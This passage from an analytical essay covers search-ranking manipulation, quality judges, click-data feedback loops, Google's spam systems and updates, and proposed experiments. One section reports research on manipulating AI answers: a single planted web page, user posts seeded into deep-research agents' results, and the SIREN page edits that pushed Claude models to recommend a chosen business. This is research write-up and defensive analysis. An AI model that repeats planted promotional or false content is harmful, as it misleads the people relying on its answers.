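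Readers can also leave a web page, which has no equivalent in chatbot training. A shop that sells descaling powder loses sales if its page becomes tiresome, so it has a reason to stop optimising before the page gets much worse. A site that earns money when an advertisement loads has less reason to stop.

The possibility of a peak probably carries over, because any learned judge has a limited set of training pages and publishers can write pages unlike them. Where the peak would come on a live engine is unknown, and testing a judge on ordinary pages won't reveal it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) found that evidence that a grader is useful for evaluation does not show that its scores can guide improvements. A grader's average over many outputs can be accurate even when it can't rank two slightly different versions, which is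 the comparison a publisher choosing between drafts relies on.

### Competitions between writers

Oren Kurland, Moshe Tennenholtz and colleagues at the Technion in Israel have studied people who rewrite documents to rank higher. In their competitions, several writers start with a document for the same query. A ranker whose formula they don't know orders the documents, and everyone sees the ranking and the competing texts. The writers then revise and resubmit, usually for several rounds. This resembles web search more than chatbot training does, because the ranker gives writers only positions and their rivals keep changing.

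Raifer and colleagues ran a competition in which students wrote plain-text documents of up to 150 words for 31 queries with commercial appeal, and earned course-grade bonuses for ranking well. Students tended to copy whatever had recently ranked first. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) calls this "mimicking the winner" and cites studies that found it among people, among software agents and in contests between the two. Copying is sensible because the winning document is the best available evidence of what the ranker scores highly, but it makes documents more alike and search results less varied.

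Copying can nevertheless help an individual document. Goren and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, worked with Kurland and Fiana Raiber on a program that raises a document's rank without spoiling it. The program replaces one sentence with a sentence from a document that ranked higher. To choose the pair, it learned from examples that combined two labels, each from 0 to 4. The first, r, was the number of places the swap gained. The second, c, came from people who tried to spot the replacement, and was higher when fewer of them succeeded. With equal weights, the combined label is essentially

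label = 2 × r × c / (r + c)

A swap that gains four places but reads badly (c = 1) scores 1.6, while one that gains three places and reads well (c = 3) scores 3.

The researchers applied the program to documents from the students' competition and compared its edits with the students' edits to the same documents. Five annotators judged each document, and the table shows the share of documents that at least three considered good.

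| Version | Average rank among five | High quality | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 3.25 | 100% | 82% |
| Edited by the student | 3.33 | 99% | 80% |
| Edited by the program for rank only | 2.58 | 97% | 98% |
| Edited by the program for rank and coherence | 2.67 | 98% | 99% |

The program's edits significantly improved rank and relevance, and their small differences in quality from the students' versions were not statistically significant. The ranker was learned and used 25 features computed from the text. This is some of the better evidence that optimising for rank can help readers. But the borrowed sentence was already in a higher-ranked document, so a searcher who had read that document learned nothing new from the edited one.

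The researchers also entered the program in a live contest with students on 15 queries. After one edit, its average rank improved from 3.13 to 2.67, while the students' worsened from 3.2 to 3.4. As the program kept editing, it stayed ahead of the students, but the quality of its documents fell in every round, partly because it began to repeat sentences. The share of its documents that annotators rated as high quality dropped from 100% at the start to 85% by the third round. The students' documents also declined, though less steeply. The researchers had picked good documents to begin with, so the share could not rise, and the program was designed for only a single edit.

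Documents that the researchers had taken from the earlier competition improved over the same rounds. Goren and Tennenholtz attribute this to that competition's heavy ranking penalties for low-quality documents, which they had left out of their own. The comparison isn't clean, because only 40% of those documents were of high quality in the first round, the program having received one of the good ones, and this left them more room to improve. The result is still consistent with the idea that writers improve their documents when poor quality lowers their rank.

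The contests also offer some evidence that neural rankers are harder to game. In *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), writers tried to raise one document's rank for several queries at once, and found this harder with a neural ranker than with a leading feature-based one. Web pages usually serve many queries, so the earlier contests, which used one query each, may exaggerate how easily a publisher can raise a page's rank.

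Later competitions also include documents written by language models. *CSP* (2025) simulates these competitions, and *RLRF* (2025) uses feedback from the ranker to train a language model to compete in them. In one version, several copies of the model compete over repeated rounds, so the model learns what its rivals tend to do as well as what the ranker rewards. A model trained this way is under the same kind of optimisation pressure as in the chatbot experiments, but with only the limited feedback available to publishers.

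Whether real publishers behave like the students is harder to establish. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) compared versions of pages in ClueWeb09, a 2009 web crawl, and found some of the same patterns of change as in the student competitions. But the researchers had no evidence that the pages' publishers were trying to rank for the queries used in the study.

### When gamed pages become training data

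Retraining a quality judge on click data may lead it to reward gaming. Suppose a gamed page reaches the top of the results. People click on it, partly because it is at the top, and the search engine logs those clicks as a sign that searchers wanted the page. If the engine trains its next judge on that log, as Pezzuti and colleagues trained their classifier on a commercial engine's clicks, the new judge gives higher scores to pages with the features that got the gamed page to the top, and other publishers copy those features.

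The effect of retraining on gamed pages depends on how the engine labels them. Suppose 30% of good pages and 20% of poor ones have headings that repeat common searches. A naive Bayes classifier gives such headings a weight of log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, in favour of quality. Now suppose gamed pages, all with these headings, make up a tenth of the pages labelled good. The share of pages labelled good that have such headings rises to 37%, and the weight rises to 0.62. If assessors had instead labelled the gamed pages poor, and they made up a tenth of that group, the weight would have fallen to 0.07, nearly removing the incentive to use such headings.

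*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) trained retrieval models on two versions of the same collection, one written by people and one by a language model. On a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for human text, the Contriever model scored +96.4 after training on the human version and −49.7 after training on the machine-written one. A ranker's training data can therefore determine which kind of text it favours, which may explain why other studies disagree about whether rankers prefer machine-written prose. The paper warns that this could become a feedback loop as machine-written text spreads, but it did not test this.

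Outside search, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) fed models' outputs back in as training data. This amplified gender bias in image labelling and toxicity in generated text. The bias remained more stable when training produced models about as biased as their data.

Retraining with correct labels has the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the judge k times during the optimisation should add β × d × log k to the final gold reward. Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so going from one round to two should help as much as going from four to eight. Retraining does not remove the ordinary overstatement in the best-of-n example, where half of the gain is error. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried four rounds, with a larger model providing fresh labels each time. Over-optimisation declined but did not disappear, and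 for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. Keeping the labels from all earlier rounds worked much better than the alternatives.

None of these studies followed a gamed page from the search results into a click log, through retraining and back into the results. The claim that a live engine's judge gets worse in this way is therefore still an inference, though each step is plausible. An engine can interrupt the loop by having people label a sample of highly ranked pages without seeing their rank, as long as those labels count for more than clicks in retraining.

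### When a score holds, and how to find out

A quality score is most likely to remain accurate when a publisher's drafts differ in the information they give readers and the judge penalises padding as well as rewarding coverage. It is likely to become unreliable when publishers can generate thousands of rewordings at almost no cost and the engine learns from clicks on the highest-ranked ones. Live engines fall somewhere between these cases, and outsiders can't see the scores they would need to tell where.

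A search engine could test whether publishers are gaming its quality score by adapting a method from chatbot training. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a model's answers with both the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family. If one grader is harsher, the gap between the scores stays constant, so only a widening gap counts as evidence of gaming. For web pages, people should do the stronger grader's job, since Zhou's results show that graders from different families can share errors.

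The search engine would recruit consenting site owners and divide 350 of their pages at random into two equal groups. For pages in the first group, owners would see the judge's score for each draft and could revise ten times. For pages in the second, owners would get the same payment and number of revisions, but no scores. Assessors would rate how useful each page was after the first, third and tenth revisions, without knowing its group, score or version. The experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in usefulness of 0.3 standard deviations between the groups.

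To test the feedback loop as well, the engine would publish the final pages and retrain two copies of its judge, one on the resulting clicks and the other on the assessors' ratings. If the copy trained on clicks scored new padded pages higher than the other copy did, clicks would be reinforcing the gaming.

If pages written with the score in view were still becoming more useful at the tenth revision, and were more useful than pages written without it, optimising for this judge would be improving the web. If their scores rose but they were only as useful as the other pages, publishers would be wasting effort without harming readers. If their usefulness peaked at the third revision and then fell, the search engine's operators would know roughly how much publishers can optimise for the judge before it needs retraining.

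## Whether judging publishers and networks works better on the live web

Some people who build spam defences accept that a determined publisher can revise a single page until it passes almost any judge. They conclude that an engine should look less at the page and more at who publishes it, how fast they publish, and which other publishers they work with. Mathur, Liu and other engineers at Google make this argument about online video in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, and criticise older moderation for judging one post at a time. A spammer with a generative model can keep making variations of the same video, and each one looks new to a filter that compares single files.

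One argument for judging publishers and networks is that a new site takes more money and time than a new page, because it needs a domain name, hosting and a reputation. Somebody who runs 500 sites can't manage them by hand and still make money, so they use scripts, which leave patterns in timing and infrastructure that rewording the pages doesn't remove.

The other part is statistical. Suppose spammers run 1 site in 1,000, and a certain phrase is 1.22 times as common on their pages as on honest ones. Finding it on one page raises the probability that a spammer runs the site only from 0.1% to 0.12%. Finding it on forty pages raises the probability to about 75%, if every page counts as independent evidence. But pages on one site are rarely independent. If the phrase is part of a template that an honest publisher uses for all forty pages, it appears on every one, and the pages after the first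 add no evidence.

Search engines have long judged more than single pages. The spam detector that Castillo and colleagues tested on British sites used the scores of linked hosts, and Panda could lower a whole site's ranking because one part of it had poor pages. S-CTS, described by Mathur and colleagues, goes further by looking for publishers that pretend to be unrelated and acting against them as a group.

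### Google's system for video channels

S-CTS stands for Scalable Cluster Termination System. It judges video channels, not web pages, and works in five steps.

1. A first classifier groups accounts that the same person or script probably controls. It uses Google's private data on infrastructure, the timing of events, the way accounts call Google's programming interfaces, and traces of generative tools in metadata.

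2. A second classifier scores what the accounts publish. It compares scripts and images and tags content that looks synthetic.

3. The system looks for agreement between the two. A group becomes a candidate for removal only if the accounts are very likely to be related and they publish similar content with the synthetic tag.

4. A model condenses each channel's video frames, sound and transcripts into a short written summary. This step also considers repeated terms in titles, how fast the channel uploads, and how soon it uploaded its first video.

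5. A language model reads the summary and scores the channel. Google acts automatically on channels above a high threshold and automatically approves those that look clearly acceptable. People review the rest.

Google adapts the language model in the last step by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. A program also rewrites the model's instructions. Both methods need far fewer labelled examples than full retraining, so Google should be able to respond quickly when spammers adopt a new video generator. Mathur and colleagues say they had too few labelled examples from recent generators, such as Sora and Kling, to test this properly.

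The table shows their results by category. Precision is the share of automatic decisions of that kind that were correct. Recall is the share of channels that received the decision automatically, out of all those that deserved it.

| Category | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Remove | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approve | 93% | 95% |
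| Generated sexual content | Remove | 95% | 68% |
| Generated sexual content | Approve | 88% | 95% |
| Generated shock and gore, a child-safety category | Approve | 72% | 95% |

The system's removals are more reliable than its approvals. In the shock and gore category, 28% of the channels it approved without human review should not have passed, though the paper gives no figures for removals in that category.

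These results describe only the content classifier. Mathur and colleagues explain how Google combines content and network evidence, but they give no precision or recall for the step that groups accounts. They also don't compare the whole system with the content classifier alone, so their results don't show how much the network evidence adds.

It is also unclear how widely Google has used the system. In the full paper, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) call it "evaluated" and cite test data, though they also report six months of operational results. On the abstract page, they describe it as deployed on a major video platform, which they don't name. Only the abstract page gives the number of terminations, which was 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months, an average of 2.6 channels per cluster. If every cluster had at least two channels, at least 70% of them were pairs or trios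 rather than large networks.

Liu and colleagues add that automation halved human review time, saving about 83 hours. The remaining 83 hours would allow about two seconds for each terminated channel, so either people looked at few of them or the figure covers a shorter period. Mathur and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned, but don't explain who could overturn one or how many owners appealed. If an honest owner gave up without appealing, the mistake might never be counted.

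Search Engine Journal, a trade news site, mentioned S-CTS as a possible clue to Google's August 2026 spam update, but offered no evidence that Google uses it in web search. Adapting S-CTS to web search would be difficult because a video platform hosts the accounts it judges and can see every upload, while a search engine has to infer common ownership from links, templates, hosting and timing, unless the owners also use its other services. Van Goethem and colleagues showed that outsiders can find link networks this way, but those networks had to link to their customers' sites, and the researchers could follow those links.

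### Inherited trust and honest networks

Scoring publishers gives spammers a reason to acquire one with a good score. After the August update, a user on X reported that sites automated from the start had fallen in the rankings, while some sites that were run by hand before being automated had kept their positions. The user thought the trust those sites had built up had protected them, but warned that the sample was small.

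For example, suppose an engine scores a site by the average of its pages and demotes it when the average falls below 0.50. A site has 300 hand-written pages that score 0.70. Its new owner can add 300 automated pages that score 0.30 before the average reaches 0.50. If the engine averaged only the latest 100 pages, the average would reach 0.50 after 50 automated pages. But then an honest site with a long good record would also be only 50 weak pages away from a penalty.

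Google addresses this partly with a written rule. Since March 2024, its spam policies have covered expired domain abuse, the practice of buying a lapsed domain to exploit the reputation its former owner built. An engine could also reset a site's score when its owner and subject change together. But honest businesses are also sold and change direction, so a reset would sometimes erase a reputation that the new owner had paid for fairly.

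Judging networks can also penalize honest publishers that own many sites. A chain of 40 local newspapers may share an owner, a template, a server and a publishing schedule, and so look just like a spam network. S-CTS should make this error less common because it also requires suspicious content. If the grouping step flagged 20% of honest groups and the content step flagged 2%, both would flag only 0.4%, provided the errors were independent. But the errors might be correlated. For example, a chain that used one language model to write all its weather reports could be flagged by both steps for the same reason, and the mistake would remove 40 sites instead of one.

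Mathur and colleagues argue that acting only on clusters reduces the risk of penalising individual creators who are experimenting with new tools. This approach protects somebody with one channel, but does less for an honest owner of several channels. It also protects a careful spammer who works alone.

### Lone attackers and AI-written answers

Judging networks misses spammers who work alone. These misses matter more when a language model reads a few pages and writes one answer, because a single page can supply a large part of it. Defenders of network judging had a stronger case for accepting them when a search returned a list of pages, since most of the money in spam has come from mass production.

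In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how little this takes. He told Scientific American's podcast, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had published one article on his own website, which gets little traffic. The article falsely claimed that competitive hot dog eating was popular among technology journalists and gave the results of a contest in South Dakota. He used only that site, so there was no network to detect. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini accepted his claim to be a champion.

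Gizmodo also pointed out that almost nobody searches for this topic, so his page had no competition. The test shows that the two systems would repeat a claim from one obscure source when nothing contradicted it. It is weak evidence about queries such as "best kettle", where thousands of publishers compete.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) covers more competitive subjects, including restaurants, antivirus software and investments. Deep-research agents are programs that split a question into many web searches and write a report with sources. The researchers gave three open systems 176 questions on 11 subjects. Posts on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook made up 17% to 23% of the pages the systems retrieved. The same few posts kept appearing for differently worded questions.

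Anyone who can comment on one of those pages can therefore reach many reports. To measure the effect without posting anything, the researchers changed the search results before the agents received them, adding about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the entry for one frequently retrieved page.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent received the altered entry | 61% | 76% | 57% |
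| Reports naming the invented product, among those runs | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| Reports naming it, among all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |

The last row is the better guide to what an attacker could expect, because the attacker can't force an agent to retrieve the page. In a further test with 460 questions about medical supplements, 99 runs received the planted text and 46 reports, or 10% of the total, recommended a nonexistent compound. All three systems ran on GPT-4o mini, which is now old, and newer models may reject planted text more often. The researchers didn't attack commercial systems, but they found that 12.1% of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research were user posts, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's equivalent, so exposure probably differs a great deal between products.

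Scoring publishers does little against this attack, because the planted text benefits from the reputation of the site it appears on. The engine could block such sites entirely. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them for Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still consider this a loss of quality, because the automatic score mostly reflects how well the model writes and may miss the value of first-hand advice. Looking for odd text also did little, because the planted passages were more fluent than the honest posts around them.

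Forums may be better placed than search engines to judge accounts, because they can see each member's history, which search engines mostly can't. After an early version of the study became public, moderators of a forum about supplements said they were already facing such attacks, and they changed their moderation practices.

A business can also try this on its own website. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, collected the pages that two Claude models had found for recommendation questions, edited one page, and gave the whole set back to the model. A program with up to 20 attempts at each type of edit moved a chosen business to first place in 62 of 124 trials, and the successful edits worked about 80% of the time in fresh sessions. Content-based manipulation generally did better than prompt injection, so a filter for hidden commands would have missed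 many of the successful edits.

This experiment always gave the model the edited page in the same position, whereas a live search engine might have ranked it lower or filtered it out. The experiment still shows how much one publisher can gain once its page reaches the model.

### Google's policies and updates since 2024

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), a study by Janek Bevendorff and colleagues that predates the current policies, tracked 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the results used affiliate links, which pay the publisher when a reader buys something, although only a small share of the product reviews on the web did. Pages with more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text. Google's updates improved its results only temporarily. A review with affiliate links can still be useful, so the study measured a commercial incentive and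 some signs of low quality, not gaming itself.

In March 2024 Google added three spam policies that concern publishers more than the wording of pages. Besides expired domain abuse, they cover scaled content abuse, which means publishing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, and site reputation abuse, which means placing outsiders' pages on an established site to exploit its standing. Google said that the accompanying ranking changes cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, but it didn't publish the data needed to check this.

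On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, its two kinds of AI-written search answer. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) used the research by Zhang and colleagues to explain why Google would struggle to enforce this at the source. Google can punish a planted forum comment under these policies only after someone recognises that it was planted.

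Google then enforced its policies more often, or at least announced enforcement more often. In a column for Search Engine Journal, the search consultant Lily Ray counted four spam updates in 2026, in March, June, August and September, compared with one in all of 2025. Ray also reported that Google's Gary Illyes said at an event in Barcelona that scaled content was becoming more of a problem than link spam. *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) relays an attendee's account that Google attributed the extra updates to the growth in new content and said it was using AI to catch more spam.

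Google describes a spam update as a notable improvement to its automatic detection systems, such as SpamBrain. In guidance quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026), Google tells site owners that a site may recover if the systems learn over several months that it complies. This suggests that Google keeps a record of a site's behaviour instead of judging each page afresh. Google would not tell the outlet what share of searches the September update affected.

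More frequent updates show that Google is putting more effort into fighting spam, but not that it is succeeding. Four updates in a year could mean that detection has improved, that spam has grown, or both. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Google's John Mueller about list articles written to influence AI answers, he replied that the systems would eventually catch up. This is an employee's prediction, and in making it he conceded that some of these tactics work for now.

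### Why a fall in rankings does not identify its cause

Most of what outsiders know about the effects of these updates comes from search marketers. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's AI answers cite lists in which a company ranks itself first less often than before. Ray studied 100 searches for business software and also found that answers citing such a list left out the company behind it 83% of the time.

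Rijo points out that Ray has a commercial stake, since consultancies like hers sell audits and recovery services. Her observations may still be accurate, but they don't show that Google penalised the lists. The 83% would mean more if she could compare it with how often Google recommends similar companies that publish no such list.

Ray's chart of the November core update, a general revision of Google's ranking, showed sections of six unnamed sites losing visibility quickly while the sites' main product pages held steady, as described in Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (2026). Each of those sections repeated one template thousands of times, for example with a page for every telephone area code. Taylor (2026), in *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, compared the update to Panda.

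If Google had lowered its opinion of these publishers as a whole, their product pages should have fallen too. A judge that scored whole folders would produce the pattern Ray saw, but so would one that scored each page separately, because pages built from the same template would get similar scores. The chart can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The six sites were also selected because they fell, so they don't show how many similar sites didn't.

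Timing doesn't establish the cause either. The table lists the core and spam updates that Google announced from late March to November 2026. The dates come from Search Engine Journal's *Google's November 2026 Core Update Starts Rolling Out* (2026) and the later report that the November update had finished.

| Update | Began | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| March core update | 27 March | 8 April |
| May core update | 21 May | 2 June |
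| June spam update | 24 June | 26 June |
| August spam update | 18 August | 21 August |
| September spam update | 24 September | 8 October |
| November core update | 10 November | 24 November |

Google also changes its ranking without announcing it. *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (Schwartz, 2026) describes several unconfirmed updates around October. Human reviewers can also impose penalties during an automatic update, and *Daily Search Forum Recap* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reported that marketers were seeing more of these manual penalties in the weeks around the September update. A site that fell in the rankings in early October may therefore have fallen because of an improved SpamBrain, a manual penalty or an unrelated ranking change. It may also have lost the benefit of links from other sites that Google had stopped counting, or its competitors may have improved.

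The measurements also have problems. One consultant found that third-party ranking tools gave erratic results early in the November update. Automated clicks inflated some sites' figures just before the update, and the first full week after it included Thanksgiving and Black Friday. While the core update was still under way, Google also released what Search Engine Roundtable's *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026) calls the company's biggest search update, with a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

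A large fall in rank among automated sites means little unless it is compared with what happened to similar hand-run sites. Suppose 60 of 100 automated sites lose rank during a spam update. If 55 of 100 hand-run sites on the same subjects also lose rank, the update barely distinguished between the two groups. Consultants whose clients seek help after a fall see mostly sites that lost rank. After the August update, some publishers reported that their AI-written pages had risen.

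By early December Google had announced no spam update after September's, but it had given notice of another core update later that month. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Preannounces December 2026 Core Update* (2026) links this unusual notice to fair-ranking requirements from the UK's competition authority. Advance notice lets outsiders choose a set of sites and record their rankings before the update, instead of choosing sites after they have fallen. The rankings still would not show which of Google's systems moved the sites. Search Engine Journal's *Google Announces December 2026 Core Update Ahead Of Rollout* (2026) warns that if the new update starts soon after the last one, later figures may reflect both.

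### The records an engine would need to share

A search engine could first measure how much gaming comes from networks. Assessors would rate the usefulness of a random sample of highly ranked pages without knowing who published them, and the engine would check whether the publishers of the overrated pages controlled other sites. If 160 of 400 overrated pages belonged to networks, even a perfect network detector could remove only about 40% of the problem, give or take 5 percentage points. The engine would probably miss some connections, so it should investigate the publishers in this sample more thoroughly than it could across the whole web.

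To explain why particular sites fell, a search engine would need to keep each site's page, publisher and network scores from before and after an update, along with any penalty from a human reviewer. Engineers could then rerun the same searches, restoring one score at a time to its old value. If a site recovered only when they restored the network score, the change in that score had caused the fall.

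These records would not show whether judging publishers works better than judging pages, so the engine would also need an experiment. It could randomly divide 1,200 groups of sites that its network classifier had flagged into four equal sets. It would apply only page scores to the first set, only publisher and network scores to the second, all of these scores to the third, and none to the fourth, which would be the control. The thresholds would have to penalise the same share of honest pages under each method, since a harsher method would otherwise catch more spam just by flagging more pages overall.

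Assessors would rate the results for searches in which these sites had ranked, and investigators would check after six months how many owners had come back under new names. With 300 groups in each set, the engine would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between return rates of 20% and 30%. If network penalties made results more useful and fewer owners returned, the case for judging publishers to fight this kind of spam would be strong. If the owners bought older domains and regained their rankings, the engine would only have raised their costs for a few months.
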